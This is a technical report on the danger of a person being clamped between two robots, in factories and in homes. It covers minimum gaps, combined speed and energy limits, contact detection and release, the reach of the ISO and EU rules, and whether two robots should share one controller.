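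A DGUV rule could bring the second arm into an ordinary test. When measuring, the tester must not rely on any limit that isn't a certified safety function, and has to switch such limits off or assume the worst case, including the greatest possible force, speed and range. Suppose an ordinary program step keeps the right arm at least 30 cm from the worker's hand. Since that step is not a safety function, the tester has to assume that the right arm can be directly behind the hand. DGUV doesn't explicitly apply the rule to a second arm, but it defines the robot system as including every robot in it.

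### Finding the worst moment

An assessor who considers the second robot still has to work out when the gap between the two robots is smallest. Suppose the left arm repeats its task every 12 seconds and the right arm every 15 seconds. If the assessor divides each task into one-second steps, the two arms can be in 180 combinations of positions. If they start together and keep exact time, only 60 of these occur, because the pattern repeats every minute. If one arm sometimes waits for a part, all 180 can eventually occur. Watching the left arm for one full cycle would show 12 of them.

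Testing all 180 combinations would be impractical. At the 0.87 hours that Kirschner and colleagues needed for one position and one body part, it would take about 157 hours, or four working weeks. The arms are far apart in most combinations, so an assessor can first use the geometry of the cell to find the few moments when a hand or a body would just fit between them, and then measure only those. DGUV accepts a similar shortcut for single robots, where good path planning can reduce the measurements to a few selected contacts.

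A computer simulation is well suited to the first step because it can test every combination without putting anyone at risk. To find clamps between two robots, it would have to move both arms on their real timing, including waits and restarts. The simulated worker would have to recoil and flinch as well as follow the work instructions. Besides checking for collisions between the arms, the simulation would have to report a narrowing gap around a body part as a hazard, even when neither robot has exceeded its own limits.

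In 2017, DGUV hoped robot manufacturers would develop simulation tools to replace measurements, but none was available then. ABB's software for the CRB 15000 now calculates permissible speeds for a known contact, which is a different task from finding out that the contact can happen.

A clamping hazard can also appear after the assessment is finished. DGUV recommends yearly inspections and notes that contact forces may change after a new program, a new part, a repair, or wear in the joints and brakes. With two robots, a new program for the right arm can turn a harmless bump from the left arm into a clamp, even though the left arm itself hasn't changed. An inspector who measures only the reprogrammed arm would probably miss this hazard.

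OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a robot's safety settings, to find out quickly whether anyone has changed them. This detects changes to the settings, but both checksums may stay the same if someone moves one of the right arm's waiting positions by 20 cm without changing its safety limits, even though the move closes the gap behind the worker's hand.

### What accident reports add

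OSHA describes four robot accidents, one of which pinned a worker. The worker had entered the area of a material-handling robot while it was running automatically, and the back end of the robot's arm pressed the worker against a post, which the accident report called a "safety pole". OSHA suggests that the fencing was at fault because it let someone enter without stopping the robot, and that the post was badly placed.

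The post played the role of a second robot. It was harmless by itself and became dangerous only when the robot's arm swung toward it. Because it never moved, it was easier to foresee than a second robot would be, but the installation's designers still put it in the wrong place.

In the other three accidents, the robot struck the worker. One worker was programming a robot that moved unexpectedly. Another was servicing a robot when a colleague accidentally switched on the power. The third cleaned a sensor, which then signaled the robot to resume its program. None of the four descriptions mentions a second robot or identifies the robot as force-limited. The pinned worker's robot evidently relied on fencing to keep people away, so that accident shows how a person can get caught but not how a force-limited robot would have behaved.

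Four examples chosen to illustrate causes can't show how often people get caught between two robots. Counting accidents by type would not necessarily help either, because OSHA puts being struck and being caught between objects under one heading. The total for that heading would not show how many people were caught against a second robot rather than a post. Someone would have to read the individual reports to find out what was on each side of the person, including whether a driverless vehicle had trapped them against another vehicle or a shelf.

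OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. During this work, people are often within reach of the robot and other machines at the same time. An assessment that covers only normal production would miss the risk to a technician who adjusts one robot while the other keeps working behind her.

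To work near a robot under power, a technician normally holds an enabling device, a switch that lets the robot move only while she keeps it in its middle position. If she lets go or squeezes harder in alarm, the robot stops. OSHA points out that other equipment stops too if the integrator has connected it to the same device. If only the left arm is connected, the right arm will keep moving when she lets go, while the left arm stands still on her other side.

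## What can keep the gap open or release the person?

The surest way to prevent a clamp is to keep the two robots far enough apart that a hand or body always fits between them. If the task doesn't allow that, an integrator can limit how fast the robots approach each other, have software slow them when a clamp becomes possible, and make them release the person after contact. Measures that act early need little or no communication between the robots, while a coordinated release depends on both robots' positions, forces and motor states. Most research behind these measures used one robot, so applying it to a pair is an inference unless stated otherwise.

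### Leaving enough room

ISO 13854, *Safety of machinery* (2017), sets minimum gaps to keep machines from crushing people. It defines a crushing zone to include two moving parts that approach each other, so it applies to two robots. The minimum gap is 500 mm for the body, 300 mm for the head in its worst position and 180 mm for a leg. A summary by the standards seller iTeh, also titled *Safety of machinery*, adds 120 mm for an arm and 100 mm for a hand. The summary also gives 25 mm for a "fist", presumably a mistake for "finger", so an integrator should check the arm and hand values in the standard.

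By these values, the two arms 8 cm apart in the earlier example are 2 cm too close for a hand. If several parts of the body could enter the gap, it must be wide enough for the largest one. A worker who can lean in to look for a dropped screw needs 300 mm for her head, or 500 mm if her trunk could enter too. ISO also asks designers to consider thick clothing and tools. If there isn't enough room for the largest part, a guard with a small opening can keep it out. For example, a fixed panel at the bench could have a slot that admits a hand but not a head.

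Two moving robots have to preserve the gap between them at all times, including while they brake, but a layout drawing shows it at only one moment. Suppose each arm moves toward the other at 0.25 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to respond to a stop command and then needs 3 cm to stop. The gap shrinks by 5 cm while the arms respond and by another 6 cm while they brake. To leave 10 cm for a hand, they have to receive the command while they are still at least 21 cm apart.

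The simplest arrangement confines each arm to its own space with a certified position limit. If the two spaces are at least 10 cm apart, with stopping distances included, neither robot needs any data about the other. However, the arms can't pass parts to each other.

If two arms have to share a space, an interlock can let one in only while the other is outside. The interlock has to confirm that the other arm has left and can't return, because a moving arm can still clamp a person against one that has stopped inside the space. Mobile robots need each other's positions and planned routes, since the gap between them can close anywhere.

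These gaps protect only against crushing. ISO excludes impact and shearing, so an arm that keeps the minimum gap can still bump a hand too hard.

### One speed limit for two arms

If the gap can become narrower than a hand, the arms have to move slowly enough to keep the clamping force within the limit. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the ISO/TS 15066 force formula as a limit on relative speed, v ≤ F/√(μk). For a hand between two arms, an assessor can use the closing speed of the arms as v.

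This gives a convenient rule. Let a be the highest speed at which the left arm may clamp the hand against an immovable surface, and b the same for the right arm. In the formula, a² = F²/(m₁k) and b² = F²/(m₂k), where m₁ and m₂ are the arms' effective masses. Since 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂, the highest closing speed c is

c = √(a² + b²)

For two arms of 10.87 kg and a limit of 140 N, a and b are each about 0.155 m/s, and c is about 0.219 m/s. The left arm may therefore approach at 0.15 m/s while the right arm approaches at 0.06 m/s. If both approach at 0.15 m/s, they are too fast together, although either arm could approach at that speed alone.

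The assessor has to enforce a and b as well as c, because either arm may stop. Suppose both arms move to the right at 0.5 m/s with the worker's hand between them, so their closing speed is zero. If the right arm makes a protective stop and the left arm doesn't, the closing speed rises to 0.5 m/s, more than three times the left arm's own limit.

A fixed limit of 0.10 m/s for each arm satisfies all three conditions without communication, but an arm then takes ten seconds to travel a meter. To share the permitted speed more flexibly, each controller needs the other arm's current speed and direction from a certified source. If the right arm's effective mass is unknown, the assessor can treat the arm as very heavy, and the rule then limits the total closing speed to about 0.155 m/s. A test with both arms has to confirm these values.

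Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi also propose a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which raises the arm's permitted speed. They compared it with conventional controllers in simulations. Using it on the left arm would raise a and c, but b would still limit the right arm.

### Predicting a clamp before contact

A permanent speed limit wastes time when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes SARA shield, software by Thumm, Balletshofer, Althoff and others that slows a robot only when contact is possible. It also predicts whether the contact would be free or constrained. In each control cycle, it takes these steps:

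1. It plans the next short movement and adds a braking maneuver that would bring the robot to rest.
2. It calculates all the space that each robot link and each part of the person's body could occupy during that time. It assumes that a body part can move at up to 1.6 m/s, and it allows for measurement errors and delays.
3. If the robot's space and the person's space don't overlap, contact is impossible and the movement passes.
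4. If they overlap, the software checks whether the body part could also touch a fixed surface or another link of the same robot.
5. It rules out a clamp if the gap stays wider than the body part, if every point of the link moves away from the other surface, or if the robot's construction makes a clamp between those links impossible.
6. It compares the link's kinetic energy with the limit for a free contact or for a clamp.
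7. If the whole movement passes, the robot carries it out. If any part fails, the robot follows the last braking maneuver that passed.

Checking every point in step 5 matters because an arm can turn so that the point nearest a surface moves away from it while the arm's far end swings closer. For the width of a body part, the software uses a value that 95% of people don't exceed. If two hands could touch each other, it adds their widths and treats them as one body part.

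The table gives the energy limits for a hand. The speeds are calculated for an arm with an effective mass of 10.87 kg.

| Shape of the robot's surface | Clamp | Free contact |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.30 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.30 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.09 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.60 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.06 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.26 m/s) |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J (0.14 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.40 m/s) |

Oddly, the limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt surface. The blunt limit comes from ISO, while the wedge limit comes from the injury experiments with pig feet. An integrator would do better to use the blunt limit as the maximum for every shape.

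In the two-mass model, 0.49 J produces a peak force of about 271 N on a clamped hand, which is just below the transient limit but almost twice the quasi-static limit. SARA shield limits the initial impact and relies on a separate reaction after contact to limit the lasting force.

To measure how much time SARA shield saves, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. The team then simulated the robot's movements around the recorded people. With a blunt tool, SARA shield completed 92.6% of the path that an unrestricted robot would have covered, compared with 59.2% for a method that stops the robot just before contact becomes possible. On a real Schunk arm, the figures were 93.7% and 55.9%.

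Without distinguishing free contact from clamping, SARA shield completed only 82.3% of the path. A gain from this distinction makes sense for sharp tools, but the gain was about as large with a blunt tool, for which the free-contact and clamping limits are the same. The limits in the table therefore can't explain the gain with the blunt tool.

The team also measured the force of simulated clamps five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. All 100 measurements stayed within the limits the team had set. Within 100 milliseconds, a force sensor on the arm triggered the reaction that limited the lasting force.

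In free contact, the robot struck a pendulum 145 times, and the pendulum never swung higher than the energy limit allowed. This is weaker evidence because the pendulum may take up only part of the robot's energy, so the robot may have had more than the swing shows.

### Adding a second robot to the prediction

SARA shield considers only fixed surroundings and other links of the same robot as clamping surfaces, not a second, independently controlled robot. An integrator could enter a parked arm as a fixed object, provided it stays parked. If a moving arm's whole range were entered as one large fixed object, Step 5 might wrongly rule out a clamp because the left arm is moving away, even though the right arm could be following it.

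The test for two links of the same robot is a better starting point because it already accounts for their relative speed. To use it for separate robots, the software would need the second robot's position, speed and planned movement for the whole period, including braking. Both controllers would need a common clock and a known maximum delay. If they plan at the same time, each may use an outdated path for the other, so they would have to take turns or follow a shared planner.

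The energy check would also have to use the combined energy of both robots. If two 10.87 kg arms each move toward the other at 0.30 m/s, each has about 0.49 J and would pass the check for a blunt clamp on a hand. Together they have 0.98 J, which would produce about 383 N. To keep the total below 0.49 J, each arm would have to slow to about 0.21 m/s.

SARA shield treats a fully stopped robot as safe, but a moving robot can still clamp a person against it. The moving robot therefore has to keep checking the gap after the other robot has stopped.

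Some controllers limit energy directly. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes a controller that accelerates the robot by drawing on an energy budget, called a tank, which it can't exceed. If something pushes the robot in its direction of motion, the extra energy could take it over the limit, so the controller adds damping to remove that energy. A second robot pushing through a person's hand would be one such source of energy.

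Two robots with separate tanks could together deliver twice the permitted energy, so they would have to divide one budget between them. The tank also doesn't limit a steady squeeze, because a robot transfers energy only while it moves. Once the hand has stopped it, the robot can keep pressing without using up its budget, so it needs a separate force limit. Benzi and colleagues tested their controller only in simulation.

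### Detecting a clamp after contact

Parallel robots provide the best evidence on how a robot can detect a clamp with its own sensors. A hand can get caught where one of their legs folds. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues built a detection system for a three-legged robot.

Their software calculates how the robot's momentum should change under its motors, friction and gravity. Any difference from the measured change must come from an outside force. A neural network uses the estimated force to classify the contact as a bump or a clamp. A second network identifies which leg has caught the hand. It relies partly on geometry, because a force on a leg reaches the platform along a line through the joint that connects them.

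The first network correctly classified 85% of the bump data and 80% of the clamp data. The second network identified the correct leg in more than 90% of the data. The team tested both networks in postures it had not used for training, but on only one robot.

A clamp between two separate arms is in one respect harder to detect than a clamp in the parallel robot. In the parallel robot, both sides of the clamp press on the same machine, but each separate arm measures only the force on its own side. If that force persists, the person may be clamped or may only be leaning on the arm.

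If the arms share their force estimates, a clamp on a resting hand should show up as two roughly equal and opposite forces along the same line. Detecting this would require synchronized measurements and a common coordinate system. Motor current can't be used to estimate the force on an arm held by its brakes, because the motors aren't carrying the load. Given these difficulties, it would be safer to treat any contact as a clamp when the other robot is close enough to trap the body part.

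### Yielding and retreating

Mohammad and colleagues compared three reactions. The robot could yield by switching off all motor force except what it needed to support its own weight. It could retreat 5 cm along the line of the measured force, or turn its platform 5° to open the folded leg.

Yielding worked best after a bump, ending the contact in 34 milliseconds compared with 74 for retreating. In a clamp, yielding did not free the trapped object, which the team attributes to effects the controller didn't compensate for, such as the magnetic resistance of the motors. Retreating opened a clamp fastest. Across the team's experiments with retreating and opening, contact ended within 130 milliseconds. Yielding is therefore better as a backup than as the main release.

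The team used yielding as a backup in case the robot's first reaction was wrong. A force of 10 N triggered a retreat or an opening movement, and if the force rose to 40 N, the robot yielded instead. In a clamp between two arms, a rising force could mean that the left arm has moved the wrong way or that the right arm is following it.

A controller can also slow down its own retreat. In one set of collisions, contact lasted 55 milliseconds with the softest setting and 100 milliseconds with the stiffest. The retreat began at the position the robot was supposed to reach, which was inside the object it had hit, so the spring-like controller kept pressing at first. For a quick release, the retreat should begin from the arm's actual position.

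In the later *SafePR* tests, the robot ended 72 bumps and clamps in 25 to 275 milliseconds each, at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. Retreating can drive one of the robot's legs into another or bring the robot into a posture where its motors lose control of the platform, so the software prioritizes avoiding both over retreating. With two arms, it would also have to consider the other arm and anyone standing nearby.

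### Stopping together

A shared protective stop halts both robots when either one detects contact. It works best if it acts on the first bump, before the hand reaches the second arm. Suppose the left arm touches the worker's palm when the right arm is 5 cm behind her hand, and the arms are moving toward each other at 0.25 m/s each. The gap closes in 0.1 seconds. If detection takes 40 milliseconds and the signal takes another 10, 2.5 cm of the gap is left, and each arm has 1.25 cm in which to stop.

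The arm must be sensitive enough to detect that bump. In the earlier calculation, hitting a free hand at this speed produces a peak force of only about 52 N. If the left arm stops only at 100 N, it will not send a signal until the hand is already trapped.

Once both arms are touching the hand, an arm that continues at 0.25 m/s adds about 19 N every millisecond, given the hand stiffness used earlier. A 10-millisecond delay in stopping adds nearly 190 N, so each arm needs its own contact detection as well as the shared signal.

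The signal has to pass in both directions. Each robot has to confirm to the other that it has come to rest and report whether it is braked or still under power.

### Releasing together

Stopping both arms can leave the hand trapped, so the robots may need a shared release too. One possible sequence is:

1. Both arms stop with their drives on.
2. Each controller sets its target to the arm's actual position, so that neither arm keeps pressing like a stretched spring.
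3. The arm with more free space behind it retreats while the other stays still.
4. If the force rises, the retreating arm stops and yields.
5. Neither arm resumes its task until the person is clear and someone has restarted the robots.

The second arm has to stay still because it would otherwise follow the hand. A few millimeters of retreat relieve the force, but the arms have to move apart by 7 cm to restore the minimum gap of 10 cm around a hand 3 cm thick. The 5 cm retreat used for the parallel robot would leave an 8 cm gap, which is probably enough to pull the hand out but less than the standard requires.

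The automatic release sequence needs drive power on at least one arm. If the shared stop cuts power to both, neither can retreat until someone restores it. A stop that keeps the drives on avoids this, but then the control system has to hold the arms reliably. The workplace also needs a manual way to separate the arms, because a power failure would disable the automatic release.

Delay can make the release fail as well as the stop, because the gap doesn't open while the right arm advances as fast as the left arm retreats. The left arm could wait for confirmation that the right arm has stopped, but only briefly, because waiting keeps the person clamped longer.

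When communication is lost, both robots usually stop. That is sensible before contact, but after contact it can keep the clamp closed. A better backup is for each arm to retreat a short distance in the direction of the force it measures. A trapped hand pushes the left arm to the left and the right arm to the right, so two arms that follow this rule should separate without exchanging messages. An arm that has no power or can't measure the force has to stay where it is, and the other has to open the gap alone.

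A retreat can also trap someone else. If a colleague is standing between the left arm and a shelf, a 7 cm retreat by that arm might free the worker's hand but trap the colleague. The right arm should then retreat instead, or each arm should move half the distance if both have room. To choose, the controllers need to detect people behind both arms. If they can't, the integrator has to reserve enough clear space behind each arm for both the retreat and a person.

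If people block the retreat paths of both robots, the only automatic option left may be to let the arms yield when pushed. The motors would have to compensate for friction and magnetic resistance as well as weight, so that the trapped worker or a colleague could push an arm away by hand.

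## Who checks the combination when the robots are in a home?

In a home, nobody is clearly responsible for checking two robots together. A factory has an integrator who assesses the whole robot cell, but a family that buys a laundry robot from one company and a humanoid robot from another has nobody in that role. Each company assesses its own product without knowing how heavy or fast the other robot will be, or how it will react to a push.

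Suppose a man is standing in his hallway when the laundry robot rolls out of the bedroom behind him and stops because he is in the way. The humanoid then comes from the kitchen and bumps into his chest, and he steps back into the laundry robot. The mechanics are the same as at the factory bench, but the robots clamp his torso instead of a hand.

### Where the factory standards stop

ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for robot installations, does not apply to consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, healthcare, or machines that lift or carry people. In the companion standard for the robot itself, ISO describes an industrial environment as a workplace that is closed to the public and open only to working adults.

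These exclusions depend on where a robot works, not how it is built. If someone moved the left arm from the bench to a home kitchen, the standard and the contact limits in its Annex M would no longer apply, even with the same motors and force setting. A manufacturer could still adopt the limits voluntarily, but they come from tests on mostly healthy adults, and toddlers may also be present in a home.

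Even in a factory, when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of the platform's movement. A company with two such robots needs another standard for those hazards.

### What applies to service robots

ISO 13482 is the standard for service robots. When the current edition came out, ISO (2014) warned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognized pain or injury limits for impacts. The factory limits followed two years later. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482* describes a companion report with test methods, including some for collision injury and for force control in intended and unintended contact. A laboratory can therefore measure how hard a home robot hits, but the 2014 edition had no agreed limits to compare the result with.

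ISO's nearly finished draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional service. The manufacturer and the supplier must meet its safety requirements, but neither usually sees the home where the robot will work.

The draft has sections on collisions, physical contact and force control. It defines a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, but the definition gives no number. Its binding references include ISO 13854, the standard on minimum gaps, but not the factory standards that contain the contact limits. It also tells readers to consider whether the figures in some referenced standards suit elderly people and children.

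Neither of two related headings in the draft describes a person between two independent robots. One is about a single command device that controls several robots. The other mentions "uncoordinated motion", but it is in the chapter on wearable robots, where the concern is presumably the robot and its wearer.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents a broader criticism by Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher. Lee argues that the revision addresses hazard identification, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of human-robot collaboration. That objection is fair for two robots in a hallway, but it would be wrong to conclude that home robots have no force tests, since the companion report describes some.

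In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was a final draft awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the standard may be published soon or may already have been.

### What applies to humanoids

Most humanoids have to balance actively, as a person does. When ISO's members proposed a safety standard for industrial robots that balance this way, ISO noted that none existed or was in development, although companies were already using the robots. The proposal became ISO 25785-1, which was a committee draft in June 2026.

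ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will not cover homes either. It is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for other settings. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, for example by remote control. A separate Part 2 will cover integration, and any rules for several robots in one place would probably appear there.

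Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. That suggests completion in mid-2028 at the earliest. A delay would not be surprising, since the revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

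*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) presents recommendations from a humanoid study group set up by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and is not itself a standard. Prather, Keller and their colleagues argue that existing robot safety standards mostly assume a fixed or statically stable base. For home assistants, they list privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and functional limits in cluttered rooms as the main risks. They recommend strengthening ISO 13482 and developing consumer certification.

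| Text | Covers homes? | Contact limits | More than one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | No | Force and pressure limits in Annex M | Sections on multi-robot and adjacent cells |
| ISO 13482, 2024 draft | Yes | Sections on collisions, contact and force control | Section on one command device for several robots |
| ISO 25785-1, committee draft | No | None in ISO's summary | Integration left to Part 2 |
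| IEEE study, 2025 | Discusses them | Recommends extending the factory standards for factory work | Proposes classifying robots by whether their own arms share a workspace |

The text with the clearest limits and the most explicit sections on multiple robots excludes homes. That may change, as ISO also has a working draft, dated April 2026, of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. The draft acknowledges that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

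### When two machines count as one

European law treats an assembly of machines as a single machine if they serve the same end and are arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole. Whoever puts that assembly on the market has to assess all of it. The Machinery Directive treats assemblies this way, and so does the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace it on January 20, 2027.

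Under the European Commission's guide to the old directive, machines form an assembly if they perform a common function, the operation of each directly affects the others, and they have a common control system. Machines that are connected but function independently do not form an assembly. The guide predates the new regulation, but the definition has hardly changed.

Two humanoids sold as a pair to make beds together would probably qualify. The two robots in the hallway would not, because one is doing laundry, the other is walking to the bedroom, and they affect each other only by getting in each other's way. A home-automation app that starts both at nine o'clock probably doesn't change this, since each robot still does its own job. These examples are interpretations of the definition.

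For machines designed to work together, the law requires the stop controls to also halt related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. In the factory standard, ISO links the directive's version of this rule to the clause on integrating robot cells. The two robots in the hallway were not designed to work together, so pressing the humanoid's stop button need not affect the laundry robot.

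Under the new regulation, a private user who substantially modifies a machine for their own use does not take on a manufacturer's duties. If the resident links the two robots through an app, he is therefore probably not responsible for formally assessing the pair.

Each manufacturer still has to consider foreseeable situations, and another robot in the hallway becomes more foreseeable as sales grow. But no manufacturer can test every combination. The IEEE study group counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. With 160 models, there are 12,720 possible pairs of different models, not counting laundry robots and other machines without legs.

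### What a manufacturer can check alone

For a hand between two robots, the two-mass model offers a way around this problem. Suppose each manufacturer finds the highest speed at which its robot may clamp a hand against a wall. Call these speeds *a* and *b*. The highest permitted closing speed for the pair is √(a² + b²), as derived earlier. If each manufacturer limits its robot to 71% of its own speed near people, the robots approach each other at no more than

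(a + b)/√2 ≤ √(a² + b²)

The inequality holds for any two robots, so neither manufacturer needs to know the other's mass. For example, if *a* is 0.155 m/s and *b* is 0.10 m/s, the robots approach each other at about 0.180 m/s, just under the permitted 0.184 m/s. The rule also works if one robot stops, because the other is still below its own limit.

This calculation covers only the initial impact and has not been tested as a safety rule. It leaves out motors that keep pushing, and both manufacturers would have to use the same force limit for the same kind of person. The speed limit is also so low that a robot could use it only when someone was within reach.

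### What is different about a humanoid

Unlike a fixed arm, a walking humanoid moves its entire mass. Prather and Keller give an average weight of 66 kg for humanoids. If a robot of that weight walked into a clamped person's back at 0.25 m/s, the two-mass model would give a peak force of about 380 N. The figure for the factory arm is 154 N, and the quasi-static limit is 210 N.

If a second humanoid hit the chest at the same speed, the peak force there would be about 321 N, more than twice the limit of 140 N. These figures treat each robot as a rigid block. A real robot bends at its joints, which should reduce the peak, but it may also lean in and keep pushing.

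Lighter robots reduce the force, but it can still exceed the quasi-static limit. In its October 2025 launch material, 1X gives a mass of about 30 kg for NEO, its humanoid for homes. In the same calculation, 30 kg produces 256 N on the back, which is over that limit. 1X also advertises that NEO can lift more than 68 kg, which takes a force of about 670 N. This doesn't show how hard the robot would press on a person, since its software may limit the force to much less.

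Figure, another American company, gives a mass of 61 kg for its Figure 03. It has covered the robot in soft textiles and says that the fingertips can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams. Sensitive fingertips do not help if the robot's back blocks the person's way out. Prather and Keller's group found that all the humanoids in its 2025 survey had hard coverings except those from 1X and Clone.

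Like other two-armed robots, a humanoid can clamp a person by itself, and its job may even involve something similar. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed, and point out that this goes beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. If two robots did the lifting, the person would be between them on purpose, so a rule that kept the robots apart would prevent the task.

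### Why cutting the power can make things worse

A fixed arm usually becomes safer when its brakes engage and its power goes off, although it may keep a person clamped. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid's pose may be unstable even with its brakes on and its power off. The robot can fall and trap whoever or whatever is underneath, including a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

The average humanoid weighs about 650 N, more than four times the quasi-static limit for the chest. If its center of mass is 80 cm above the floor, a complete fall releases about 500 joules, while the factory arm in the earlier example had 0.34 joules. Only some of the fall's energy would go into a person, but even a small share would be far more than the arm could deliver.

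If an emergency stop cut the humanoid's power while it was leaning on the man in the hallway, he would have to hold it up, and the laundry robot behind him might keep him from stepping out of the way. A better stop would keep the balance system running while the humanoid stepped back. Prather and Keller note that movements like these, made before the robot comes to rest, can create new hazards, such as an arm swinging out to keep the robot upright.

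Standards often require that a stop introduce no new hazards, which is difficult for a robot that has to move to stay standing. According to Prather and Keller, the usual reliability ratings also don't suit balancing robots well, because they measure dangerous failures per hour. A balancing robot can fall without any component failing if its software responds badly to a floor or a push.

Active balance may help in a clamp. If the man pushes a humanoid, it may step to avoid falling, and a step backward would open the gap, whereas a braked arm would not move. But the robot might also step toward him, so nobody should rely on this to free him. A humanoid on a wide wheeled base can stay upright without power, but its locked wheels may then hold the clamp closed.

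### One controller or two?

Companies have already shown humanoids working together. In February 2025, Figure presented Helix, a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and spoken or written instructions. Two Figure robots used it to put away groceries and hand items to each other. Each ran an identical copy of the network on its own onboard computer, with no central controller.

In March 2025, the Chinese company UBTECH announced that several of its Walker S1 humanoids had worked together in a Zeekr car factory in Ningbo. Their tasks included carrying loads together. A central system planned the work, and each robot controlled its own movements. Both accounts come from the companies and describe the robots' tasks but not contact with a person caught between them.

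Two humanoids have four arms, which make six possible pairs. Each robot's own two arms form one pair, and the other four pairs combine an arm from each robot. With separate controllers, each robot has exact positions only for its own arms and must track the other's with its cameras. A shared controller can track all six pairs and coordinate a release.

The drawback of a shared system is that one mistake can affect both robots. Suppose a vision system fails to detect a person once in 1,000 encounters. Two independent systems would both miss him about once in a million encounters, but with a shared system both robots would miss him once in 1,000 and might move toward him from both sides. Independence helps less when one robot is already standing behind him, because a single mistake by the other can then clamp him between them.

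Two separate controllers aren't necessarily independent. Two robots of the same model probably have the same software and blind spots, and they may have the same security flaws. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth vulnerability in several Unitree robots, including humanoids. An attacker could take control of one robot and use it to infect others within range, even if the owner had never connected them.

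The safer arrangement is probably a shared planner with separate protection in each robot. The planner can coordinate the robots' paths and the release of a clamped person, while each robot keeps its own force limit and contact detection, which the planner cannot switch off. A harmful command could still send both robots toward the man, but each would limit how hard it pressed on him. For humanoids, the balance system also has to keep working if the planner fails.

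Two robots that share a controller are also more likely to count legally as an assembly, which gives one company a reason to examine what happens between them. Robots from different manufacturers would need a common way to exchange data before they could coordinate the release of a clamped person. Until they have one, each can only treat the other as an obstacle that might move.
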